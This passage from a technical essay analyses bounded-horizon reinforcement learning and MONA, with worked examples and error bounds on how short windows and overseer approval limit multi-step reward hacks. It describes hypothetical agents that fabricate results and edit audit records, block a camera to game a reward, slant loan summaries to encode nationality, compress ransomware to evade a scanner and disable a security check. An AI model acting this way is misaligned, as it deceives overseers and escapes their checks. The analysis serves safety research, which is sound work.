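3. At step 3, an audit penalizes fabricated results with a reward of −4. If the agent can edit the audit record, it earns 2 instead.

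Suppose the agent can edit the record. The single policy learns to do so at step 3, because editing yields 2 instead of −4. At step 2, fabricating results now yields 4 + 2 = 6, versus 4 for honest work. At step 1, getting access yields 1 + 4 = 5, again versus 4. The agent thus learns a three-step hack that earns 7 in total, although no action received credit for more than two rewards.

If the agent cannot edit the record, fabricating results at step 2 earns 4 − 4 = 0, so the policy works honestly at that step. Getting access at step 1 then earns only 1 + 2 = 3, so the policy works honestly from the start. The reward at step 3 determines whether the agent seeks access, even though it lies outside the first action's window.

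| Scheme | If the agent can edit the record | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Gets access, fabricates, edits (7) | Gets access, then works honestly (5) |
| Fixed blocks | Gets access, fabricates, edits (7) | Gets access, fabricates, incurs the penalty (1) |
| Single policy | Gets access, fabricates, edits (7) | Works honestly throughout (6) |

Under replanning and fixed blocks, the first action is the same in both columns, so the reward at step 3 does not affect it. Those schemes are no safer here, because the agent gets access to the log in both columns. A two-step plan to get access and fabricate results looks better than honest work. With a single policy, the later reward can encourage the first step of a hack, but a later penalty can also discourage it.

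Training can build longer hacks in the same way, starting from the last action and working backwards. Each added action has to increase reward within its own window, given that the policy already takes the action after it. The agent also has to try these actions during training.

The effect is weaker than in ordinary RL because each link must earn more than honest work within its own window. Suppose fabricating results earned only 2.5, but editing the record afterward earned 100. An agent that already had access would fabricate results. At step 1, however, getting access would earn 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, less than the 4 for honest work, so a policy with a two-step window would not seek access. Ordinary RL would credit the first action with the full 103.5. If a hack has to begin with N or more steps that each earn less than honest work, its first action gets less credit than honest work, however large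 the eventual reward.

The same issue arises in finance, where banks and their regulators measure risk over a moving horizon, such as the next ten days. Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, argue that an investor who considers tomorrow's decisions must also consider tomorrow's horizon, which extends one day further. Repeating the argument extends the horizon until it practically disappears. That conclusion is too strong for a trained policy, because later rewards affect which actions follow but never enter the sum directly. With N = 2, the single policy still harvests the forest more than half the time, which it would not do if the horizon had disappeared.

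In an online discussion of MONA, a commenter compared the agent at successive steps to generations in an economic model. Each generation maximizes its own utility and can predict what the next will do, but does not value the next generation's utility for its own sake. Generations may then work against one another or try to restrict their successors' choices. One of MONA's authors agreed that the problems were related, but hoped there would be little conflict because the overseer is supposed to make long-term plans possible. The author thought conflict could still arise if the overseer were bad enough. The forest example fits this reply, because the conflict disappears once the overseer rates the intact stock above 0.7.

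The experiments in the MONA paper do not test how strong this effect is. Farquhar and colleagues describe the value iteration in their grid world as equivalent to optimizing a policy over M steps. But it is a form of replanning, so the results for longer windows may not carry over to a single policy. The language-model episodes have only two steps, so a window of N = 2 includes all the reward.

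## Terminal estimates learned from outcomes

In the examples so far, the terminal estimate came from an overseer or an expert and stayed the same while the agent trained. Most reinforcement learning methods instead learn this estimate from data. The training program trains a second neural network, called a *critic*, to predict the agent's later rewards from any state, using the rewards the agent actually earns. The program keeps updating the critic as the agent's policy changes.

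A critic covers every state, costs little to run and improves with experience, so it might seem a convenient replacement for the overseer. But it removes the limit that a short window was supposed to impose. Let $V^\pi$ be the value function of the agent's current policy π, which is what the critic learns to predict. For any first action followed by π,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{k}r_k+\gamma^{N}V^{\pi}(s_N)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}r_k\Big]$$

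The critic's term adds back the expected total of the rewards that the window leaves out. N does not appear on the right-hand side of the equation, so an action gets the same expected credit whether the window covers one step or every step.

In the workshop example, under the policy "run when good, service when worn", a good machine is worth 12 and a worn one 4. Servicing a worn machine gets a credit of 4 with either a one-step window (−2 + ½ × 12) or a two-step window (−2 + ½ × 10 + ¼ × 4). Running the worn machine gets 3 with either window.

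Real critics make errors, and an error of $e$ at the end of the window changes the credit by $\gamma^N e$. A longer window relies less on the critic but includes more of the random variation between episodes. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) point out in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* that shortening the window in this setting reduces variance but adds bias. Developers choose $N$ to make learning faster or steadier, and the goal of training is still the full return.

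### A one-step window that rewards blocking the camera

In Camera Dropbox, each box earns a reward of 1 and each step incurs a penalty of 0.01. Suppose the agent can push a box either towards the hole or in front of the camera. Both moves incur the same penalty, so a one-step agent's choice depends entirely on the terminal estimate.

After the honest move, the agent needs three more steps to finish, for 0.97. After blocking the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole in ten more steps, for 1.90. If it manages only one box and then waits 40 steps for the deadline, it gets 0.60. A critic that has learned from many such episodes rates the blocked state at

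$$0.60+1.30\,q$$

where $q$ is the fraction of those episodes in which the agent gets both boxes in. An unskilled agent with q = 0.1 gives the blocked state a value of 0.73, and training discourages blocking. At q = 0.3 the value is 0.99, slightly more than the honest move's 0.97, and training begins to favour blocking. The agent then spends more time with the camera blocked, gets better at finishing, and pushes the rating up towards 1.90.

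The window included one reward throughout. Information about the second box affected the decision through the critic, and a more accurate critic made the hack more attractive. If approval came from a policy that pushes in one box, as in MONA's main grid-world experiments, it would not rise as the agent became more skilled.

The source of a terminal estimate matters because a fixed estimate limits the agent to the foresight already built into it, while one updated from the agent's own results incorporates whatever the agent discovers.

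### Short windows before 2025

Earlier RL research used both kinds of estimate. Sun and colleagues used a fixed one. They trained an agent with ordinary RL until it stopped improving, treated it as the expert, and learned a value function from recordings of its behaviour. They then trained a new agent on windows of $k$ steps, adding the change in the expert's value to the reward at every step. This is difference approval, so the added terms telescope to a single judgement at the end of the window.

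They also built a task in which a one-step window fails badly. The agent moves between a top row of states, which cost nothing, and a bottom row, which costs 1 per step. The true remaining costs are 0 for the top row and 1 for the bottom, but the estimated costs are slightly above one half for the top and slightly below it for the bottom. A one-step agent therefore always moves to the bottom row, for a total cost of 9 with γ = 0.9. A two-step agent with the same faulty estimate stays in the top row because it counts the next state's cost directly.

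In the experiments on simulated robots, the value function was much less accurate because the recordings covered only a small part of the possible states. Agents with a one-step window learned very little, and good performance required windows of about 20–30% of the episode. This result is discouraging for someone building an overseer's estimate from recorded human work, because an agent can easily reach states that the recordings don't cover.

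A fixed estimate is also only as safe as the expert it comes from. In Camera Dropbox, Sun and colleagues' procedure would start from an expert trained with ordinary RL. That expert blocks the camera, so the new agent would learn to block it too.

Cheng and colleagues also started from an estimate learned in advance, which they call a heuristic, $h$. They changed the reward and discount factor to

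$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

with λ between 0 and 1. This is the same as a window of random length. After each step the window closes with probability 1 − λ, and the heuristic stands in for everything later. The average length is 1/(1 − λ) steps. (The estimate appears at every step, but the weight 1 − λ prevents the overcounting that made per-step approval reward waiting.)

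On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent performed best when λ stayed near 0.95, an average horizon of 20 steps. Performance fell when λ rose above 0.98, or 50 steps. The general method still raises λ towards 1 during training, because Cheng and colleagues regarded the heuristic as a source of error to phase out once the agent had enough data.

*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest case of a short window with a learned critic. Its simulator calculates how a small change in an action changes later rewards, which lets the training program improve the policy directly. These calculations become numerically unstable when carried through 1,000 steps, so Xu and colleagues cut each episode into windows of 32 steps and added a critic's estimate at the end of each. The resulting objective is $J_N$ with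 $W=V^\pi$.

Xu and colleagues' agents learned to run for the whole episode, including a humanoid driven by 152 simulated muscles. On the humanoid task, their method reached the performance of PPO, a standard RL algorithm, more than 17 times faster than PPO did. When they removed the critic, the agents did not learn a reasonable policy. A four-legged robot trained by a comparison method with no critic and a 128-step window leaned forward and stood still.

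They also tried six window lengths from 4 to 128 steps on the four-legged robot, and 16 and 32 worked best. Very short windows gave worse value estimates, and long ones made the optimization harder. They kept the window short for numerical reasons and used the critic to estimate rewards beyond it. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses a version of this approach that learns from images, and lists windows of 8 to 32 steps.

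### Critics inside a predictive controller

TD-MPC2, an MPC method for simulated robots, learns a model of the robot, plans a few steps ahead with it, and uses a critic as the terminal estimate. It also trains a separate policy that suggests actions to the planner, and the critic evaluates this policy.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's estimates with the rewards that this separate policy earned. The critic overestimated them by 15% for a simple hopping robot, 231% for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% on two tasks with a humanoid that has 61 controls. These errors did not shrink towards zero with more training.

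Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the two policies. The planner collects the data, and it chooses better actions than the separate policy does. The critic must estimate the reward the separate policy would earn, including after actions that the planner never takes. If the critic overrates such an action, no recorded outcome corrects the error. The error then spreads, because the critic's training targets for one state include its own estimates for the next.

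Their remedy adds a term that keeps the separate policy close to the planner's recorded actions. It takes fewer than ten lines of code and more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid movement tasks. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) goes further by training the separate policy to imitate the planner.

Learned terminal values can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that a TD-MPC2 critic trained without the planner greatly underestimated the returns of a stronger policy and gave almost the same value to every episode. Training with the planner partly corrected this, apparently because the agent then visited better states.

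Both errors arise where the critic lacks data on how much reward good behaviour gains or poor behaviour loses. The natural fix is to train the critic on data that resembles what the system does when it runs. For a robot with a trustworthy reward, this is clearly an improvement.

### Truncated responses in language models

Reasoning language models can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, and waiting for the longest responses leaves hardware idle. Several recent methods therefore train on responses that are cut short. They differ in whether they still count rewards that would come after the cut.

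In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, the model writes at most 8,000 tokens before each update, and unfinished responses continue in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens in all. The only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. An unfinished piece contains no reward, so the credit for its tokens comes entirely from changes in a critic's estimate of success. The critic is trained on the final results of finished responses.

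The effective window is much shorter than 8,000 tokens. The method multiplies the weight on each successive change in the critic's estimate by 0.95, so a token's credit depends mainly on the next 20 or so tokens. Yet the model learned to solve problems whose answers came thousands of tokens later. It scored 62% on a 2024 mathematics competition, while the best of the other methods compared scored 60%. The method also cut training time by 60% relative to standard PPO with long responses.

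*PS-PPO* (2026) has no critic and trains on the opening part of each response. This truncation saves computation but does not shorten the horizon, because the reward still depends on the whole response.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) comes closer to a real bound. The model answers several problems in one response, and its reward is the fraction it gets right. In one example, four responses to the same three problems are all cut off, after giving 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers. Their rewards differ from the average by −⅓, 0, ⅓ and 0, so the model can still learn from them. Nothing estimates the missing part, so an answer that would have come after the cut has no effect on the update.

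A developer can test any such scheme by changing a reward beyond the window, retraining whatever produces the terminal estimate, and checking whether the credit inside the window changes. The credit will change if the estimate comes from a learned critic.

### Six ways to construct approval

The same test applies to overseers, because a person can also base a judgement on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The six methods differ mainly in how much the approval depends on outcomes.

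| How the overseer arrives at approval | Who finishes the task | Source of the score | What can still earn undeserved approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish it themselves | Overseer, in imagination | Forecast | Steps that wrongly seem useful for the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Agent, unobserved | Forecast | Steps that wrongly seem useful for a plan the overseer can follow |
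| Delegates the forecast to a market or research team | Depends on the forecast | Forecast | Hacks that the forecasters foresee and do not report |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | Overseer | Observed result | Hacks that the overseer completes unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Agent | Observed result | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and scores the result as RL would | Agent | Observed result | Everything that ordinary RL would reward |

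In the last row, approval directly measures what a critic predicts, and a perfect simulator gives nearly the same incentives. An imperfect simulator at least prevents the agent from learning hacks that depend on features the simulator lacks. But Farquhar and colleagues note that a developer could then use ordinary RL inside the simulator equally well.

The main language-model experiments by Farquhar and colleagues used the overseer's prediction of an action's usefulness. Relying more on outcomes should generally produce higher measured rewards, since the agent can then learn strategies that the overseer would not have thought of, but some of those strategies will be hacks. Farquhar and colleagues leave measuring the best balance between predictions and outcomes to later work.

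The table's order does not settle every comparison. A forecast can be as informative about outcomes as an observation if the forecaster knows the agent well. Conversely, an overseer who personally finishes the task observes a real result but may not know how to complete the agent's hack. The comparison depends on whether a hack that would benefit the agent later also raises the approval now.

### Approval from a frozen model

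Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval on invented loan applications. A language model first summarizes an application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The model is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalizes summaries that mention nationality. But the correct decisions in the data match nationality every time and match whether income exceeds expenses only 70% of the time. The model can therefore get more reward by hiding the nationality in the summary and using it in the decision.

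A one-step window prevented this when the monitor's score served as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on an outcome instead. A frozen model, which training no longer changes, read the summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The window was still one step long, and the agent had no reason to cooperate with its later self.

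The hack returned. The agent learned to describe applicants of one nationality more favourably than the other, and the tone affected the frozen model's output. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's decisions changed too.

This is unsurprising given how the task is scored. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a frozen model that judges by income and expenses earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If a slanted summary leads it to decide by nationality in a fraction $q$ of cases, the average rises to $0.4 + 0.6q$, so even a slight influence earns the agent more approval. The frozen model never has to learn a code, because the agent can learn by trial and error which wording works.

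It is debatable whether this is still a multi-step hack. In ordinary RL the hack takes two steps, writing the summary and making the decision. Here the frozen model makes the decision when the approval is calculated, so the agent gets the whole gain from writing the summary. Outcome-based approval has turned a multi-step hack into a single-step one, and MONA was not meant to prevent single-step hacks.

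Another experiment suggests that the hack did not need much coordination. Farquhar and colleagues took summaries from different stages of an agent's training with ordinary RL and gave them to a frozen model. Early in training, the frozen model earned nearly as much reward from the summaries as the agent did. Later, the agent's decisions became much better than the frozen model's, which suggests that its summaries and decisions had adapted to each other. Approval from a frozen model can bring back the simpler form of the hack, which works on an untrained reader. A person who finishes tasks from the agent's notes could be swayed in the same way.

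### Improving the estimate without the agent's results

Control engineers have good reason to correct a terminal cost with data from the running process. The terminal cost is meant to estimate the costs the controller will incur beyond its horizon, and those costs can be measured as the process runs. Cheng and colleagues mention earlier work on real robots that tuned the value function this way throughout learning.

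In bounded-horizon training, learning terminal estimates from outcomes brings back the incentive that the short window was meant to remove. The agent's record shows which states lead to high reward, but that reward may come from a hack, which is why the developer uses a short window. However, an overseer who ignores all results cannot correct honest mistakes. For example, an overseer who wrongly expected 40 minutes of trouble from a repaired test suite would keep approving a 30-minute replacement, because the agent would never try the 3-minute repair.

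Correcting the overseer only occasionally slows the problem without solving it. Suppose an overseer in Camera Dropbox initially rates a blocked camera at 0.60. After each training run, the overseer looks at a few exploratory episodes in which the agent blocked the camera and earned 1.90, and moves the rating a tenth of the way towards that figure. The rating is 0.95 after three runs and 1.05 after four. It has then passed the honest move's 0.97, and the next one-step agent will learn to block the camera. (A learned approval model, like the one in Heath's replication, raises the same concern if its training data include the agent's results.)

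The developer can instead learn the estimate from results that the agent did not produce, such as records of how people's own projects went. The estimate can then be fixed before training begins, and Theorem C.4 applies if it accurately describes what those people would earn. The main difficulty is that the estimate may be inaccurate for states outside the records, a problem Sun and colleagues also met. A longer window would compensate, but it would also give the agent more opportunities for hacks.

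Alternatively, the overseer could study the agent's results but revise a forecast only after understanding why a result was good. The overseer could then improve the test-suite estimate, and would reject the camera hack if they noticed the blocked camera. But the overseer would again need to detect hacks, a need MONA was designed to avoid.

Keeping results from the overseer has a drawback even where safety is the only concern, because seeing the consequences of an answer can reveal that it only sounded good. Sycophancy, for example, is a single-step hack in which an AI system tells users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2025), who showed overseers simulated consequences of the system's answers in order to reduce it. Farquhar and colleagues would still base approval on foresight and use other methods against single-step hacks, because an overseer who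 rewards good consequences also rewards the agent for arranging them.

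## Weighing errors in the reward against errors in the judgement

A longer window puts more weight on the specified reward and less on the terminal estimate. That suits a control engineer, who trusts the stage cost, but a developer who uses bounded-horizon training trusts the overseer's judgement more than the reward. Whether a longer window helps therefore seems to depend on which has the larger error, the reward or the judgement.

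### When only the judgement is wrong

Suppose first that the specified reward is exactly what the developer intended. Let V be the best achievable total of intended reward from each state, and let the overseer's estimate W be within ε of V everywhere. An agent that replans at every step with an N-step window then loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{N}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the best policy. Bertsekas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, gives this as the standard bound for MPC with an approximate terminal cost. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, credit the one-step version to Singh and Yee.

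The overseer's estimate comes after N steps, so discounting shrinks its error to γᴺε. The overseer may overrate the end of a bad plan and underrate the end of a good one, which doubles the possible error. The agent can choose a worse plan for this reason at every step, and adding up the discounted losses gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the total loss is at most 18ε for one step, 7ε for ten and 0.1ε for fifty.

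Some versions of the bound are much smaller because they have 1 − γᴺ in the denominator. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) proves one for an agent that carries out all N planned steps before planning again. In this fixed-block scheme, the agent can be misled only once per block.

### Adding errors in the reward

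Now let the specified reward differ from the intended one by up to δ at every step. The score that the agent gives to a plan can then be wrong by γᴺε from the overseer, plus δ for the first reward, γδ for the second, and so on up to the Nth. Doubling this and adding it up over all later decisions, as before, limits the loss of intended reward to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big[\gamma^{N}\varepsilon+(1-\gamma^{N})\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big]$$

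The bracket is a weighted average of ε and δ/(1 − γ), and a longer window moves weight from ε to δ/(1 − γ). The average therefore moves steadily in one direction as the window grows, so an intermediate window never gives the best limit. The shortest window gives the best limit if ε is below δ/(1 − γ), and the longest window does if ε is above it.

That looks like a usable rule for choosing a window, but it comes from a loose calculation. With a ten-step window, the calculation charges a reward error ten steps ahead to the current decision, and then charges it again to each of the next nine decisions as the window moves. The agent collects that reward only once. A more careful calculation separates three shortfalls:

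1. The agent could plan the truly best actions, so its first plan scores at least V minus the bracket above.
2. The specified reward that it goes on to earn can fall short of that score, because the overseer may have promised more than the following steps deliver. One more step can reveal an excess of at most (1 + γ)ε + δ. Over the whole run this adds up to at most γᴺ[(1 + γ)ε + δ]/(1 − γ).
3. The specified total can exceed the intended total by at most δ/(1 − γ).

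The sum of the three simplifies to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big[\gamma^{N}\varepsilon+\delta\big]$$

The table compares the two brackets for γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, so δ/(1 − γ) = 1. Multiplying an entry by 20 gives the limit on the loss.

| Window N | Loose bracket, ε = 3 | Careful bracket, ε = 3 | Loose bracket, ε = 0.5 | Careful bracket, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
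| 10 | 1.70 | 1.15 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

For ε = 0.5 the loose bracket gets worse as the window grows, while the careful one improves. The careful bracket improves with N whatever the sizes of ε and δ, so the rule about δ/(1 − γ) was an artefact. (If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so any entry above 0.5 guarantees nothing.)

Published results agree with the careful version where they can be compared. The one-step theorem of Bhardwaj and colleagues reduces to the same expression when the agent predicts its next state correctly. In their theorem for longer windows, the error in the cost function contributes 2δ/(1 − γ) at every window length. A lemma in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) implies the same limit of 2δ/(1 − γ) for an unlimited window.

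Even with a perfect overseer (ε = 0), the limit on the loss is 2δ/(1 − γ) for every window. A one-step agent still misjudges the immediate reward, and in the worst case it does so at every step and loses as much as an agent with unlimited foresight. So the sizes of the two errors cannot justify a short window by themselves, and the justification has to come from where the reward errors occur.

### Hacks that need setting up

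The worst case above allows a reward error at every step, available immediately. Multi-step reward hacks are different, because the agent has to prepare them. Suppose the specified reward is correct until the agent has completed m set-up steps, and can be wrong by δ after that. A window of m steps or fewer then contains no wrong reward, and the limit on the loss is

$$\frac{2\gamma^{N}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for } N\le m,\qquad \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big[\gamma^{N}\varepsilon+\delta\big]\ \text{ for } N>m$$

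The limit falls as the window grows to m steps, jumps at m + 1, and then falls again towards 2δ/(1 − γ). The best guarantee comes from a window of exactly m steps if

$$\gamma^{m}\varepsilon<\delta$$

and from the longest window otherwise. With γ = 0.9, m = 10, ε = 3 and δ = 5, the limit is 54 for one step, 21 for ten, 119 for eleven and 100 for an unlimited window. If δ were only 0.1 and the hack needed two set-up steps, the longest window would be best, because avoiding such a small error would not be worth the lost foresight. For a single-step hack, m is zero, and no window is short enough to exclude it.

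The guarantee for short windows has two conditions. The agent must not complete part of the set-up by accident, since it would then be fewer than m steps from the hack. The overseer's rating must also stay within ε of the intended value in states where the set-up is partly complete. An overseer who forecasts the *specified* reward can fail the second condition, since even a perfect forecast of that reward can differ from the intended value by up to δ/(1 − γ).

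The software agent with the slow test suite provides an example of an intermediate window. As before, the suite wastes one minute per step until the agent repairs it, which takes 3 minutes. Suppose a security check also takes one minute per step, and the agent can disable it by spending 3 extra minutes on each of four consecutive steps. The specified reward counts only minutes, but each step without the check does the developer as much harm as losing 5 minutes. The overseer rates all states equally, so its judgement doesn't help.

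Disabling the check takes 12 minutes and saves N − 4 minutes within the window, so it is worthwhile only if N is above 16. The repair is worthwhile if N is above 3. The agent is indifferent about the repair at N = 3 and about disabling the check at N = 16. The totals below are for a 50-step episode with replanning.

| Window N | What the agent does | Minutes recorded | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
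| 1 or 2 | Leaves both alone | 100 | 100 |
| 4 to 15 | Repairs the suite | 53 | 53 |
| 17 or more | Repairs the suite and disables the check | 19 | 249 |

The safe range extends well beyond the four set-up steps because the hack must also make up for what the agent loses by using it. A better overseer would extend the range at the lower end, since each minute of credit for a repaired suite shortens the window the agent needs by one step, to a minimum of one. So the intermediate window is useful here only because the overseer's judgement is poor. The same pattern appears in the MONA grid world when the approval is noisy.

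Monitoring can change m. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that controls a computer, has to make money, and discovers that it can send ransomware. A basic scanner of outgoing code would catch this, but if the developer trains the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code first. The scanner has then removed a short hack and left one with an extra set-up step. Ordinary RL gives credit for set-up steps, however many the developer's patches add. With a one-step window, the agent gains nothing by compressing the code unless the overseer sees some reason to approve of it.

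### Errors that grow with the horizon

An intermediate window can also be best when the specified reward is perfectly correct, if the agent has learned about its environment from limited data. Jiang and colleagues study an agent that tries each action n times in each state, estimates where the actions lead, and plans as if its estimates were exact. They control its foresight with a discount factor γ below the true one. Writing H for 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, their bound on the loss becomes

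$$R_{\max}\big[\,H_{\text{true}}-H+2H^{2}\sigma\,\big]$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and σ is a measure of sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Looking further ahead reduces the loss from short-sightedness in proportion to H, but the possible damage from bad estimates grows with H².

If we treat σ as constant, the best horizon is 1/(4σ). With a true horizon of 100 and σ = 0.01, that is 25 steps, and four times as much data would double it to 50. In practice σ rises somewhat with H, which favours shorter horizons. The bound is very pessimistic. For a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, reaching σ = 0.01 with 95% confidence could take about 68,000 samples of each action in each state.

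The effect itself appears with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded ten-step runs. The best discount factor for planning was on average well below 0.99, and it rose as the agent got more data. They found the same pattern in a planner that knew the rules but could simulate only a limited number of futures. An intermediate search depth was always best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

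They explain this as overfitting. An agent that counts only immediate rewards has one best policy (barring ties), wherever its actions lead. As the horizon grows, more policies could be optimal depending on where actions lead, until almost every policy could be. The agent then has more ways to pick a policy that fits the noise in its data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same U-shaped trade-off when the planner explores more at random or chooses from simpler policies.

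A wrong model of the environment has a similar effect in MPC, because prediction errors compound along the plan. *HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planning window of a trained controller and found that the best length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than with the usual six-step window. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that a longer window helps when errors in the value function outweigh those in the model.

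Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid choosing one window by averaging the scores from windows of every length up to a maximum, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. In one test, their controller had to swing up a pole on a cart, using a model in which both had half their true mass. With a maximum window of 64 steps, the controller did poorly when λ was 0.95 or more, and its performance also began to drop when λ was below 0.6. Starting with λ near 1 and reducing it as the learned value function improved worked best.

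Such an average would protect less well against reward hacks than a fixed window. With λ = 0.8, a wrong reward that arrives after ten set-up steps still gets about 9% of its normal weight, whereas a ten-step window gives it none. A large enough reward could therefore make the hack worthwhile under the average.

More data shrinks estimation errors, but it does not correct a badly specified reward. An agent with more experience may only learn to hack the reward more reliably. Farquhar and colleagues, discussing earlier work on short horizons, note that overfitting is a failure to generalise, whereas reward hacking can occur even when generalisation is perfect. To limit overfitting, Jiang and colleagues chose the discount factor by cross-validation, testing each candidate on data held back from planning, and came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data. But a developer who tested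 windows this way with the specified reward would tend to select one long enough for the hack. To avoid this, the test would need some held-out measure of what the developer intended.

### Ngo and Shah on approval and reward

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that training on approval has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, disagreed. Both accepted that short-sighted training need not produce an agent that thinks only in the short term. They differed over the errors people make when judging actions and when assigning rewards.

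Ngo first showed that the two signals carry the same information. Let M(s, a) be an overseer's complete score for an action, including its expected later benefits. Then the reward

$$r(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

makes M the exact long-run value of each action. An agent trained on this reward with unlimited foresight has the same best policy as a one-step agent trained on M. In the workshop, servicing a worn machine has a score of 4 and leads to a good machine, where the best score is 12. The formula gives 4 − ½ × 12 = −2, which is the original reward for servicing. Shah accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to make the conversion. The overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit, and the agent would have to work it out again.

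The conversion also works when M is wrong. If the scores are off by at most η, the converted rewards are off by at most (1 + γ)η, and the best policy for those rewards is still the one given by M. Going from rewards to action values, an error of δ can grow to δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ = 0.99. But the errors in the converted rewards follow a pattern that makes them nearly cancel over time. Errors in an ordinary misspecified reward don't follow this pattern, so the equivalence doesn't show which signal is safer for a person to provide.

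Ngo's second argument is that foresight is difficult. Anyone can tell who won a game of Go, but an overseer who had to score AlphaGo's individual moves would have needed to understand the game at AlphaGo's level. Ngo thought this would have delayed the system by years or decades. With ordinary RL, an overseer who is unsure whether an email was a good idea can wait for the reply before rewarding or penalizing the agent. In terms of the bounds, Ngo's premise is that ε is much larger than δ for the same overseer, particularly on tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to predict. If so, a short window is a poor choice.

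Shah conceded that the handicap exists when people can specify the reward correctly. He argued, however, that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards make it useful for an agent to gain resources and avoid being switched off. An overseer approves of such steps only if they seem right, and would disapprove if a berry-collecting agent tried to seize power to collect more berries.

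Because δ is the largest reward error anywhere, "small" cannot mean a small δ. In Camera Dropbox, the specified reward is right in nearly every situation but wrong by a whole box once the camera is blocked. Shah needs reward errors to be rare but large, and to lie several steps away, where only an agent with long foresight will look for them. He also needs ε to stay moderate on the way there. These are the conditions under which γᵐε is less than δ.

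Ngo doubted that ε would stay moderate. He argued that for the agent to be competitive, the overseer must predict the consequences of its actions and judge how good they are, and so could make the same mistakes as someone who assigns rewards to those consequences. He gave the example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer who predicts the rest of the book well enough to judge the first paragraph may be swayed by the predicted propaganda. A prediction too vague to sway the overseer may also be too vague for supervising detailed work such as building a rocket. On this view, ε rises along with the reward error, and the short window gives no protection.

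Shah expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for example with help from other AI systems, and thought such an overseer could judge actions in ways other than predicting their results. Ngo also assumed a more capable overseer. They agreed that the main question was whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences.

### What a largest error leaves out

Uniform bounds such as ε and δ describe the worst error in any state, but not where the errors are or how errors in different states are related. Overrating both of the workshop's states by 5 did no harm, although it makes ε equal to 5. An overseer who overrates only the states along one harmful route may lead the agent down it even when ε is much smaller.

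Another participant in the debate thought that a dangerous plan would be hard to approve by accident, because many separate judgements would all have to support it. Suppose an overseer mistakenly approves one in ten steps of a four-step set-up. If the mistakes are independent, the overseer approves the whole sequence once in 10,000 cases. If one misunderstanding lies behind all four approvals, it is once in ten. Ngo replied that the judgements are not independent, since the overseer evaluates every step by asking whether it leads to the same outcome. The largest error is the same in both cases, so neither side can win this argument by pointing to a small ε. (The risk is higher still if training searches for the overseer's mistakes.)

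When errors are confined to parts of a task, a single window for the whole task may be a poor choice. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) estimates how much prediction error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable. This approach learned policies more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. A developer could similarly use a longer window for routine work and a one-step window wherever the agent can reach its own tests, logs or sensors. The developer would need to know roughly where the reward can go wrong, which is easier than recognising every hack but still more than MONA requires of an overseer.

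Developers could also measure whether overseers' mistakes are correlated. They could take known multi-step hacks, have different people rate the steps without seeing each other's ratings, and count how often the raters approve every step of a hack. If that happens far more often than expected from the error rate for single steps, the overseers share a blind spot, and adding more of them will not help much.

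## When optimization acts on the judgement itself

The bounds in the last section took the overseer's errors as given. But an agent that maximizes $J_N$ can pick out end states that the overseer already overrates, and it can also change what the overseer sees or believes. A controller can similarly exploit end states whose cost its terminal cost function underestimates, but it can't change how that function evaluates them.

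### Picking the end states that the judge overrates

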